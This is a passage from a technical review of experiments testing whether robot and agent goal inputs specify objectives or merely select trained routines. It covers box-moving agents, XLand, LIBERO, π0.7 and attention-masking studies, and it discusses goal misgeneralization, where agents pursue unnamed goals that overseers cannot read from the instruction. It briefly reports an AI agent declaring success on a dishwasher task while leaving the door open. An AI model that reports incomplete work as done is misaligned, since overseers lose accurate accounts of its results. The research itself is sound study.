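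In one experiment, the agents learned to carry boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighboring quarter. At test time, they had to carry the boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which takes two of the trained moves in a row. A temporal-difference agent did this almost perfectly with one box but succeeded 0% of the time with four. The Monte Carlo agents did much worse in the test than in training even with one box. In a typical failure, the agent carried one box toward the final quarter before moving the rest to the quarter in between. This produced an arrangement that never came up in training, and the agent failed to finish the task from there.

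In a second experiment, training always began with some boxes already on their targets, and the test began with none in place. The agent could solve the test by passing only through arrangements it had seen in training. Monte Carlo agents did well too. One, trained on tasks that required moving only three boxes, still performed well with four. Larger networks did better with either learning method, and network size often mattered more than the method.

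These results do not contradict those of Ghugare and colleagues, whose agents imitated fixed recordings and never estimated values. But they show that stitching needs no special mechanism if the pieces are familiar and the agent stays among familiar states. An agent that can join two trips may still fail when it reaches a state it has never seen, and an agent that pursues an objective by different means as circumstances change will often need to pass through such states.

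### Better stitching

Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, tried to improve imitation by changing how the network represents goals. They trained it to predict its own representation of later states, so that it represents a distant goal similarly to the places on the way there. A robot at the sink given the goal "table" would then act much as if it had been given "hallway", which is on the way and which it can already reach.

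On OGBench, the set of simulated tasks that Tu and colleagues also used, this raised the average success rate from 26% to 35%. In the maze tasks, each recording covered at most four cells, and the tests required longer trips. For a simulated humanoid in a medium-sized maze, success rose from 29% to 51%. In the largest maze, where the longest trips require joining about eight recordings, no method they tested reached the distant goals.

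This way of stitching resembles the lookup that Chen and colleagues described for written instructions. Better representations make it more likely that the nearest familiar goal lies on the way to the new one. But the agent does more than a pure selector because it uses the goal again at every step, so "table" triggers a different movement once the agent reaches the hallway.

In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) changed the training goals instead. They first trained a model to generate states that an agent could eventually reach after a given action by mixing the recorded behaviors. They then trained the policy on both real and generated goals, so that a recorded step from the sink toward the hallway could also count as a step toward the table. The results table gives success rates for guiding a point through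 mazes.

| Maze | Plain imitation | With imagined goals |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55% | 99% |
| Large | 26% | 97% |
| Giant | 0% | 54% |
| With teleporters | 44% | 66% |
| Average | 31% | 79% |

When a simulated four-legged "ant" navigated mazes using images, its average success rate rose from 29% to 56%. The imagined goals were much less useful when the generative model learned only from what happened later in the same recording, and the average success rate in the point mazes was then 37%. Temporal-difference learning therefore still matters for this method, even if the box-moving agents often did not need it.

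A theorem in the same paper shows how much has changed. If the policy trains only on imagined goals and the generative model is exact, it learns

P(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) Q^β(s, a, g),

where β is the average policy and Q^β, like the successor representation, gives the discounted time that an agent will spend at g if it takes action a and then follows β. This has the same form as the formula for returns. The agent still weights actions by their popularity in the recordings, but it now takes into account trips that no recording contains. The goal input covers many more pairs of start and goal, yet the agent can still prefer a popular action to a better one.

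The recordings contain no trip from the sink to the table, but the policy has practiced versions of that trip produced by the generative model. The high success rates are therefore evidence that the model can identify which places are reachable from which. They are weaker evidence that the policy could reach a goal that the model had not already generated for it to practice.

### The strongest case: XLand and AdA

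The best evidence that a simulated agent's goal input can specify an objective comes from training on a much broader range of tasks. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, colored objects and other players. Each agent received its goal as a logical combination of simple relations, such as holding a yellow cube or seeing an opponent without being seen. An automatic process kept generating tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The last generation of agents trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

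DeepMind then tested the agents on games held out from training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve. An agent that only selected among trained behaviors would be very unlikely to do this, because both the worlds and the combinations of relations were new.

However, earning some reward is a low standard for success. The agents also often moved objects around until the goal happened to be satisfied. This behavior is more than a fixed routine, because an agent needs to use its goal input to recognize that it has succeeded. But it doesn't show that the agent could predict which actions would satisfy the goal.

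AdA, which DeepMind presented in 2023, faced a harder version of the problem. Its tasks came from a pool of up to 25 billion and often had hidden rules. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched. If the goal was to hold a black pyramid and there wasn't one, the agent had to find out how to make one. AdA got several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. It adapted about as quickly as human players on 30 new hand-designed tasks.

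This is a much better test of whether an agent can vary its means, because actions that achieved a goal under one set of rules could be useless under another. AdA may well have learned one very general routine of trying things, remembering what worked and repeating it. But it can use that routine to pursue whichever goal is given in the input, and the steps it takes depend on what it has discovered about the rules. Within this family of tasks, the input does much of what an objective specification should do.

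### New goals or new combinations?

The large number of goals in XLand is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals were new combinations of familiar parts. The agents had already learned in training what it meant to hold, see or be near an object, and which shapes and colors objects could have.

Suppose a world has 12 kinds of object and 5 relations that can hold between two different kinds. There are 66 pairs of kinds, so 66 × 5 = 330 simple goals are possible. These can form 54,285 combinations of two and 5,935,160 combinations of three. An agent that had learned one routine for each simple goal and could switch between them might satisfy many of the combined goals, as long as achieving one part didn't undo another. Unlike a pure selector, it would still need to know when to switch routines and in what order to run them.

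In the maze experiments, each test paired a starting place and a goal that the agent had already started from and gone to, but never on the same trip. Similarly, in the box experiments, the agents had already seen both the starting arrangement and the target arrangement, but never together.

An XLand agent might be given a new kind of goal, such as keeping a cube moving or putting the objects in order of size. The designers would have to add a code for this goal to the goal input, and the agent would have no way to interpret it. Experiments with an artificial goal language can therefore test whether an agent uses familiar parts in new ways, but they can't show much about goals that require new parts.

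Simulators make it much easier for researchers to check every training task and confirm that a combination is absent, as Ghugare and colleagues did when they found that the older maze benchmarks were flawed. Researchers can also choose which combinations to leave out, and the results can be disappointing when they do.

A 2026 study by Lawson and colleagues included a simulated robot arm trained on recordings that each contained a single action, such as moving one block or pressing one button. The tests required several such actions. Plain imitation succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 44% when it was trained on longer recordings that mixed many actions. Imagined goals raised the success rate from 13% to 52%, but results varied widely between tasks, with the arm succeeding 84% of the time with two blocks and 31% with three. Like the box-moving agents, the arm could not always handle several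 objects even when it knew how to handle each one.

### Goals that the input does not name

An agent may also pursue goals that nobody entered. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023), a workshop paper, studied agents in a simple environment where the goal input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain why they chose one over another. The paper suggests that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, and calls this "implicit goal conditioning".

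If that is right, the scene works as a second, unlabeled goal input. For example, a household robot given the same instruction might fetch the red cup in daylight but tidy the counter when the kitchen lamp is on, because the lamp was on whenever it learned to tidy. An overseer who read only the instruction would miss the lamp's effect. To detect it, a tester would have to keep the instruction the same and change features of the scene that should be irrelevant.

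In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to find colored shapes in mazes. Some agents were trained to find one object, such as a red cross, and others were trained on one object and then on a different one. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes for each pair.

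The agents had no separate goal input, and their training had not taught them how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually affected the choices more than color did, and agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first goal.

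Brown and Young used a simple model to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, all features start at 0, the agent learns them equally fast, and the target is 1. Training on red crosses then gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. If the second stage trains on red diamonds, they start with a value of 0.5 because they are red. Training adds the missing 0.5 in equal parts to the two features, so "red" rises to 0.75 and "diamond" only to 0.25.

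| Feature or object | After red crosses | After red diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.25 |
| Red cross | 1 | 1.25 |
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 1 |

The simplified model predicts that an agent whose latest training rewarded only red diamonds will still prefer a red cross. Training doesn't correct this preference if the two objects never appear together.

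The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Its 57 parameters are the same for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

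An agent with a goal input could have similar leftover preferences. Someone might enter "red diamond" and see the agent go to red diamonds in every familiar maze, without learning that it would turn aside for a red cross. Brown and Young's results do not show how often this happens, because their agents could not receive a goal. Brown and Young also used one type of network, in mazes, with a single training run for each history. It would be easy to add a goal input to the experiment and test whether it overrides the preferences left by earlier training.

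## Experiments with robots that follow written instructions

The agents in XLand could interpret only goals that their designers had a code for. A robot that takes written instructions can receive any sentence, including one about a goal that nobody considered during its training. Its response depends on how training connected words to movements.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Most vision-language-action models start out as vision-language models, which learn to connect images with text. Engineers attach a smaller network called an action expert, which generates movements, and train the combined model on recordings of robots. In π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, the vision-language part has about 4 billion parameters and the action expert 860 million. As *π0.7* explains, the model controls a robot in a loop:

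1. The vision-language part takes in the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction.
2. The action expert reads the resulting internal activations and generates the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the company's robots.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model starts again with new images.

The standard training method rewards the model for reproducing recorded movements, given the images and the instruction. It doesn't require the model to predict whether a movement will achieve what the instruction describes, so the model can rely on whichever input is enough to predict the movement. It can ignore the words if the images are enough, or use the words to select a routine if they are enough. Both kinds of robot appear to follow instructions in familiar scenes, but only the robot that uses the words has a working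 goal input.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. They first fine-tune a model (train it further) on a small set of recordings of these tasks. Many fine-tuned models then succeed in more than 90% of trials.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the instructions with blank text. The model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object tasks and much worse only on the Long tasks. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object. The same models had done fairly well with reworded instructions, a result that could easily have been mistaken for a good understanding of language.

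In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they removed the dressing, the robot closed its gripper where the dressing usually stood.

Chen and colleagues found that LIBERO-PRO's code gave robots the old instruction but scored them on the new one, so its original scores for changed tasks are unreliable. The same fault might have affected the results for the nonsense instruction. It cannot explain the results for moved objects, because the instruction stays the same in those tests. Two of the three models, OpenVLA and π0, stopped succeeding once the object was moved slightly more than 0.2 units from its usual position.

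In three of LIBERO's four task groups, the layout of the scene is usually enough to identify the task, so a model can learn those tasks without using the instruction. The ten tasks in the Goal group all take place in the same scene, so a model that does well on them must be using the instruction in some way.

### What the robots did instead

Chen and colleagues corrected the fault and tested two fine-tuned models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. The table gives average success rates over the four groups.

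| Test | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | 96% | 92% |
| Changed appearance of objects | 87% | 77% |
| Swapped positions | 27% | 1% |
| Different task requested | 26% | 20% |

The familiar movement usually still works in the first three tests but usually fails in the last two. To find out what the robots did when they failed, the researchers ran 381 more trials with π0.5, each with a specific change to the instruction or the scene. An annotator watched every trial and compared the robot's behavior with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks from training.

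The arm repeated the original task in 200 trials, carried out another task from its training in 59, and joined parts of several tasks in 5. These familiar behaviors account for 69% of the trials. The arm met or nearly met the changed requirement in 101 trials (27%) and did nothing recognizable in the other 16. GR00T-N1.7 followed a familiar behavior in 73% of the same trials and met or nearly met the requirement in 14%.

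A second annotator independently watched 117 of the π0.5 trials and agreed with the first about 91% of the time on whether the arm was following a familiar behavior. But the 69% figure depends heavily on which changes the researchers chose. In some trials the familiar behavior could still be correct, for example when the target had moved only 10 centimetres. Excluding the two kinds of trial where this was possible raises the share to 87% of 291 trials. These percentages describe how the models fail under deliberate changes and are weak evidence of how often they would fail in ordinary use.

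The Goal tasks show most clearly that the models were not simply ignoring their instructions. The table shows what π0.5 did when the researchers reworded a familiar Goal instruction to describe a different task.

| Change to the instruction | Trials | Repeated the original task | Did another familiar task | Met or nearly met the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| New object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
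| New destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 |

With several changes at once, the new words usually led the robot to do another familiar task, though never the one the researchers had asked for. A robot that ignored its instruction would have repeated the original task nearly every time. Switching to another familiar task is how a selector should behave when it receives a goal from outside its training.

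The movements themselves were often skilled, as in the trials where the arm tracked the wrong object to its new position.

### Replacing the internal task state

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the network's activations showed which task it had selected. For 45 Goal trials in which π0.5 had carried out the wrong familiar task, they compared the activations that the action expert reads with those that each of the ten familiar instructions would have produced in the same scene. In 34 trials, the closest match was the instruction for the task that the arm had carried out. Comparing the wording alone picked out that task in only 22 trials.

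The lookup formula predicts this pattern if the network measures the distance between instructions in its own representation rather than just counting shared words. A match could still be a side effect of the choice, so the researchers also changed the activations and observed the results.

The researchers chose 50 pairs of Object tasks in which the second task's object was present in the first task's scene. While the robot worked on the first task, they replaced the activations at every decision with activations from the start of the second task. The scene, the instruction and the weights stayed the same. They ran each pair four times, along with control runs that kept activations from the first task.

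The π0.5 arm ended up nearer the second task's object in 109 of 200 altered runs, compared with 0 of 200 control runs. The GR00T-N1.7 arm did so in 121 altered runs and 0 control runs. Both models completed the first task in all 200 control runs and in none of the altered runs. Neither model ever completed the second task.

So these activations help choose the target. The failure to finish the second task is less informative, because the replacement activations came from a single moment and the action expert no longer had a live view of the scene. Even an agent with the right objective would struggle to pick something up without that view. The replacement activations also contained visual information from the second task, so they may have drawn the arm toward a location stored in them as much as toward an object.

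One test used recordings from a real robot to help separate the effect of the instruction from that of the image. The researchers replaced one or the other when they computed the activations, and checked whether the predicted movement switched to the other target. It switched in about three quarters of 48 pairs when they replaced the instruction, and in about a fifth when they replaced the image. In these models, the instruction had most of the influence over which target the robot would move toward.

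This is a limited kind of retargeting. Changing an internal state redirected the arm, as Wentworth's proposal would require, but there is no sign that a search process took the new goal as input and found a way to reach it.

### Training one instruction with several movements

To stop the instruction from predicting the movement, Chen and colleagues mirrored the LIBERO layouts so that a familiar instruction called for a new movement. They mirrored the path of the robot's hand, replayed it in the mirrored scene and kept the recording only if the robot succeeded. They put each original recording and its mirrored counterpart in the same training update.

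For π0.5, this raised average success with swapped positions from 36% to 59%. Success on changed tasks rose from 21% to 28%, even though the new recordings contained no new instructions. The comparison model trained for the same number of steps, with the same number of examples per step. All results are averages over three training runs.

An early version of the method mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which left the most prominent landmarks in nearly the same parts of the image. The model could not distinguish the scenes and so could not select the right movement, and its success rate on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the mirrored objects, solved the problem.

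The largest improvement came with a real robot arm, which had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a box. Every model trained on 400 demonstrations. For the standard model, all 400 used one layout, while for the others, 100 used that layout and 100 used each of three mirrored versions of it. The researchers then moved the objects and the box to positions that appeared in none of the layouts. The standard model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, the model trained on varied layouts in 30, and the model that also had paired training in 35.

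When the researchers swapped two cans, the standard model succeeded in 4 of 20 trials and the paired model in all 20. For this test they used a version of the paired model that had never trained on the swapped layout. In the original layout, the standard model succeeded in all 40 trials and the paired model in 37.

### How much of the problem is the training data?

The real-robot experiment is strong evidence that the training data matters, because it changed only the variety of the demonstrations and kept their number the same. Adding more of the old demonstrations does not have this effect. When Chen and colleagues quadrupled the original LIBERO data, success on swapped positions and changed tasks remained at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded π0.5 for succeeding in familiar scenes, also made little difference.

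The mistakes that remained after retraining also suggest that the model learned to use a word only where the data made that word matter. When the researchers asked for a new destination in the Spatial tasks, the original π0.5 wrongly completed the old placement in 29 of 30 trials, while the retrained model did so in only 3. When they asked for a different object, both models still picked up the bowl. The new recordings showed the same destination in different places, but every Spatial instruction was about the same black bowl.

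But the remedy closed less than half of the gap. The retrained models succeeded in about 96% of familiar tasks but only 59% of trials with swapped positions. In the 381 trials, one retrained model still followed a familiar behavior 47% of the time, although it now met or nearly met the changed requirement 48% of the time. That comparison also involves a different way of fine-tuning, so the data may not account for all of the improvement. GR00T-N1.7 improved much less with swapped positions in the Object tasks, from 0% to 7%.

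Perhaps more variety would close the rest of the gap, since the mirrored scenes cover only a few of the ways a scene can change. Training by imitation may also favor shortcuts so strongly that some will remain with any practical amount of variety. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The experiments also do not show that the retrained robot has an objective, because a robot with only a flexible routine for finding the named object would also pass the moved-target test. Someone could test for an objective by closing the lid of the box and seeing whether the robot opens it.

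### New combinations of known skills

A robot that can combine parts of the tasks it was trained on is much more useful than one that can only repeat those tasks whole. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, tested for this ability with four colored cubes and four plates in the same colors. The demonstrations showed a robot putting each cube on the plate of its own color, so they covered every cube and every plate but only 4 of the 16 combinations.

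Three models with standard fine-tuning succeeded in 99–100% of trials with the demonstrated combinations and in 1–8% of trials with the other twelve. In one trial, a real robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate, but it put the cube on the blue plate.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the robot was relying on what it saw. Once it held the blue cube, the scene looked like the demonstrations in which the blue cube went to the blue plate. The robot could also make this mistake by looking up the nearest familiar instruction, if that were the one for the blue cube and the blue plate. The two failures are easy to distinguish in principle, but a single mistake is often consistent with both.

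Giving the robots one step at a time, in the right order, was not enough to make them reliable on new combinations. Yang and colleagues trained the models on separate picking and placing segments, then had them run the two required skills in sequence. This raised success on the new combinations to only 13–26%. With a third step, pressing a colored button, success was below 6%.

The researchers' own remedy works on the network's internal representations. For each moment in a demonstration, the network computes one code for the skill that the robot needs now and another for what the cameras see. Suppose a recorded image shows the robot approaching the yellow cube. The researchers keep the image but change the instruction to a new combination that starts with the green cube. No demonstration shows the right movement for this image and instruction, so they borrow one:

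1. The network computes the skill code for the old image with the new instruction.
2. The researchers combine this code with the visual code from a moment when a robot really was picking up the green cube.
3. Training adjusts the skill code until the network predicts the movement recorded at that moment.

They also train on instructions that change only a later step, such as the choice of plate while the robot is still reaching for the cube, in which case the skill code should stay the same. Both kinds of training are necessary. With π0.5, the success rate on new combinations was 15% without the second kind and 84% with both.

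Across the three models, the full method raised the success rate on new two-step combinations to 64–84%, and on three-step combinations from about 1% to 32–63%. On the real robot, it raised successes from 9 to 43 out of 60. The researchers also changed the instruction while the retrained robot was reaching for a cube. It kept reaching if they changed only the plate, but turned toward the new cube if they changed the cube.

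If a goal input specifies an objective, the robot has to combine it with its view of the scene. Two methods each remove one way for training to succeed without this. Chen and colleagues changed the scene while keeping the same instruction, so that the words alone no longer predicted the movement. Yang and colleagues instead varied the instruction within the same scene, so the robot could not rely only on the images.

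The new combinations still had familiar parts, as in XLand. The method assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that demonstrations cover every step. A robot that can put any of the four cubes on any of the four plates has a much more useful goal input than before, but the designers still chose in advance the sixteen goals that the input could express.

### π0.7 and the air fryer

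All of these failures occurred in models fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks. π0.7 is the main evidence that a broadly trained model can do better. Its training data includes data from many kinds of robot, videos of people, web data and failed attempts, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. At run time, the prompt specifies the highest quality and no mistakes, much as a user might give a Decision Transformer a high target return.

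Some tests in *π0.7* asked the robot to do the opposite of what the training data showed. In the recordings, robots put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a bin for dirty dishes, and the researchers asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had only collected recordings of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models on both tasks, so it could follow unfamiliar instructions in familiar scenes.

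On the microwave task, the robot needed images of the near future, which a second network generates from the instructions. These images show the state the robot should bring about, so they are closer to an objective than a familiar command is. However, the second network has already determined part of what to do next.

The most interesting evidence about whether a robot uses different means to reach the same goal comes from folding shirts. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on a small two-armed robot and none on the UR5e, which has two much larger and heavier arms. On the small robot, human operators often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically, which suits the larger arms better. It succeeded in 80% of trials, about as often as experienced operators who were folding shirts with the UR5e for the first time.

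A routine that copied the recorded movements could not have done this. However, the model's training included the UR5e doing other tasks, and it may have learned from those how these arms usually grip things. It would then have combined a familiar task with a familiar way of moving. The model still used a different method, even if this doesn't show that it predicted what each grip would achieve.

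π0.7 could also do some short tasks that the company had never deliberately recorded, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, spinning a desk fan and wiping headphones with a cloth. Success rates on unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on unfamiliar robots, were often between 60% and 80%, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones.

Longer tasks required coaching. According to the announcement of *π0.7*, a robot asked simply to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and then "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a higher-level policy that gives the steps itself. On five tasks, the robot did about as well with this policy as with a human coach.

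The robot's success with coaching shows that "open the air fryer" works as an instruction in a new scene, but not that "load a sweet potato into the air fryer" specifies an objective for π0.7. The coach knew that the fryer had to be open before the potato could go in and worked out the steps, so the robot only had to carry out each one. The trained higher-level policy doesn't change this much, because it learned the order of the steps from people who already knew it. If someone left a bowl in the fryer's basket, that policy might well keep giving the usual instructions.

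People have also disagreed about how new the air-fryer task was. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with some from the public dataset DROID. It considered these quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video, an arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato.

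The company accepts that with so much data, nobody can be certain which tasks are truly new. It argues that this kind of generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that users benefit either way. This is a good answer to whether the robot will be useful, but it helps less with predicting what the robot will do. A robot that depends on pieces from its training may fail wherever a piece is missing, and nobody has a list of the pieces.

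One experiment suggests how much variety in the training data matters. The researchers trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on the new short tasks, although both had the same amount of data. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found on a much smaller scale. π0.7's better results do not contradict theirs, since both suggest that variety in training determines how far a robot can follow instructions beyond the tasks it was trained on.

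### A general-purpose agent in control

In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which had no robot training, to control a simulated two-armed robot. The agent received images from three cameras and the positions of the arms, and replied with target positions for the hands and the base. For each of 26 tasks, it also received a written description of one successful demonstration. Eight robot policies trained on 6,600 demonstrations attempted the same tasks.

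In a small pilot outside the regular tasks, the researchers gave the agent a new instruction, without a demonstration, to put a bookmark on an open book and then put a pen on the same book. The agent completed the task, but two of the trained policies failed. These were π0.5 and OpenWAM-α, which predicts future images along with its movements.

We would expect this result if the instruction specified an objective for the agent but selected a behavior in the trained policies. But the pilot involved only one new instruction, and lack of skill could explain some of the policies' failures. On the regular task of placing the bookmark, π0.5 succeeds only 55% of the time and OpenWAM-α at most 45%, compared with 90% for the agent. A fairer test would use two steps that all three can already do reliably.

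The regular tasks provide much more data. The table compares the agent with OpenWAM-α, the best of the trained policies overall.

| Tasks | Agent | OpenWAM-α |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 tasks | 46.7% | 55.3% |
| Short tasks | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| Long tasks | 27.3% | 47.6% |
| High-precision tasks | 11.3% | 32.5% |
| New objects, backgrounds and wording together | 46.2% | 44.6% |

The agent's success rate changed less than any trained policy's when the researchers varied the objects, backgrounds and wording. But these variations mostly leave the goal and the general method the same, so robustness to them is weaker evidence of an objective than robustness to a blocked route would be.

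The agent's responses to accidents are more informative. In one trial, it was carrying an apple to a bowl when the apple slipped out of its gripper. The interface didn't report this, but the agent noticed that its fingers had closed too far, then moved back for a wider view. It picked up the apple again and carried it by moving only the arm, because the base had been moving when the apple slipped. The agent recognized that its method had failed and chose another way to reach the same result.

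The agent's failures also look different from those of a selector. It succeeded in 20% of trials when inserting a peg into a hole and 10% when screwing on a nut. In every failed trial, it brought the part to the right place but failed at the final step. It was pursuing the right outcome but could not determine the fine geometry from camera images. Such failures, like a robot reaching for the red cup and knocking it over, are poor evidence that the goal input only selects a behavior.

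The agent doesn't always work out the means by itself, though. In one task involving a picture frame, the two arms had to divide the work. The agent succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with the description of a demonstration, and in only 1 without it.

In another task, the instruction was to put every bowl into a dishwasher, but the scoring also required the door to be closed. In seven trials the agent put the bowls in, left the door open and declared success. It had arguably followed the instruction as written. An overseer who read this instruction would have predicted the agent's behavior better than one who knew what the designers wanted. When an instruction specifies an objective, its wording affects behavior in ways that it does not when the instruction only selects a trained behavior.

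Yao and colleagues also let the agent hand over control to a trained policy for up to 300 simulation steps (10 seconds) at a time. This raised overall success from 46.7% to 53.0% with π0.5, and to 56.0% with a policy called InternW0-Δ. The agent could choose when to call the policy and for how long, but it could not change the policy's instruction, which was always the original task instruction. To get a dropped bottle back on the table before continuing, for example, the agent would have had to pick it up itself or rely on the policy's routine happening to include that step.

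## Evidence from inside networks

When π0.5 reaches for the place where the soup used to stand, it may have failed to find the soup, or it may have found it and reached for the old place anyway. Its behavior looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers use four main methods to study and change the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
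|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple model to predict something, such as the agent's next target, from the activations | The activations contain this information | Whether the agent uses it |
| Activation editing | Change some activations, or copy them from another run, and watch what the agent does | These activations affect behavior | Whether they stand for a goal, a belief about the scene or just the next movement |
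| Attention masking | Stop one part of the network from taking in information from another | Behavior depends on information that travels this way | Whether other routes carry the same information |
| Weight transplanting | Copy some weights from a retrained agent into the original one | A small change in the weights is enough to change what the agent pursues | Whether these weights hold a goal or a set of habits |

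The most direct evidence comes from robots that follow written instructions, because researchers can trace the effects of the goal input itself.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 is a transformer, a type of network that divides its input into small pieces called tokens. A token can stand for part of a word, a patch of a camera image or a movement. Through a process called attention, tokens take in information from one another.

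An instruction can affect the movement through two pathways. On the *image pathway*, the image tokens take in the words, so the patches that show the soup can respond to "soup", and the movement tokens then take in the image. On the *direct pathway*, the movement tokens take in the words directly.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, published in November 2026, found signs that π0.5 can locate moved objects. After an object moved, the words naming it attended to its new position about 6.4 times as strongly as to an average part of the image. In the older model π0, the ratio was 0.8. Yet both models usually reached for the object's old position. Like a successful probe, strong attention shows only that the network has the information, not that it uses it, so the researchers then masked each pathway.

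The experiment used five simulated tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another, and measured where the gripper first closed. Each row of the table covers 200 episodes.

| Masked pathway | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its old place | Closed elsewhere | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 52 | 15 |
| Image | 0 | 112 | 88 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 75 | 81 |
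| Both | 4 | 86 | 110 | 8 |

In two of the tasks, the moved object was in a place familiar from the robot's other tasks, so the robot might have reached there out of habit. The table therefore lists those cases under "elsewhere". If we count them as reaches to the moved object instead, the totals are 43 with nothing masked, 6 with the image pathway masked and 104 with the direct pathway masked.

Masking the image pathway eliminated all 29 reaches, so π0.5 was already using this information to guide the arm to the object. Masking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches and nearly halved the returns to the object's training location, so the instruction was steering the arm toward that location through the direct pathway.

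With both pathways masked, the instruction could not affect the movement, but the arm still went to the old place 86 times. The sight of a familiar scene must therefore also cause the arm to go there.

In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway masked, and in 213 of a separate 250 episodes with the image pathway masked. π0.5 seems to have learned some lookup and some grounding, and either is usually enough to reach the object when it is in its usual place.

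### Selecting and specifying at once

The researchers also gave the two pathways different instructions. In one task, the robot was supposed to pick up the orange juice. When the image tokens had no instruction and the movement tokens had an instruction for another object, the gripper closed at that object's training location in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 of 50 when neither had an instruction. Even when the image tokens had the correct instruction, giving the movement tokens the wrong one through the direct pathway sent the arm to the other object's training location 16 times. The arm never went there when that pathway was masked.

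On the direct pathway, the instruction works much like a selector because it picks out a familiar place regardless of what is there now, while on the image pathway the same words pick out an object wherever it is. The instruction does both at once, so we can't classify it as only selecting a behavior or only specifying an objective. The stronger effect determines where the arm goes. In a familiar kitchen, the two effects agree, so nobody would notice that there are two. In a rearranged kitchen, an overseer who reads "pick up the soup" can name two likely destinations but can't tell from the words which one the arm will go to.

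The image pathway specifies only a target, not a full objective. The experiments did not test whether π0.5 would find another method if something blocked its reach.

They did use the two effects to improve the robot without retraining it. Each time π0.5's flow matching predicted a direction of change, v, the researchers also computed the prediction with each pathway masked. Subtracting the masked predictions from v gives the image pathway's contribution, v_g, and the direct pathway's contribution, v_d. For v_g, they hid only the names of objects, and only from the main camera's image tokens. The robot then followed

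v + 5v_g − v_d.

Over ten tasks with moved objects, this raised how often the gripper first closed on the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on familiar tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. An existing method that strengthens the effect of the whole instruction can reduce performance if it strengthens the wrong pathway. When the requested object was the alphabet soup, that method reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

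The correction works only where the network can already locate the object. It added no successful reaches for the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little of the network's attention to the right bottle. In π0, 198 of 200 reaches still went to the old place after the direct pathway was masked. π0 and π0.5 behave similarly when they fail, but only π0.5 has a useful ability that the shortcut hides.

The masks do not separate the two effects perfectly. The word tokens take in information from the image before the movement tokens read them, so the direct pathway can carry some visual information. All the tests used one simulated robot arm.

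### Which words change the movement

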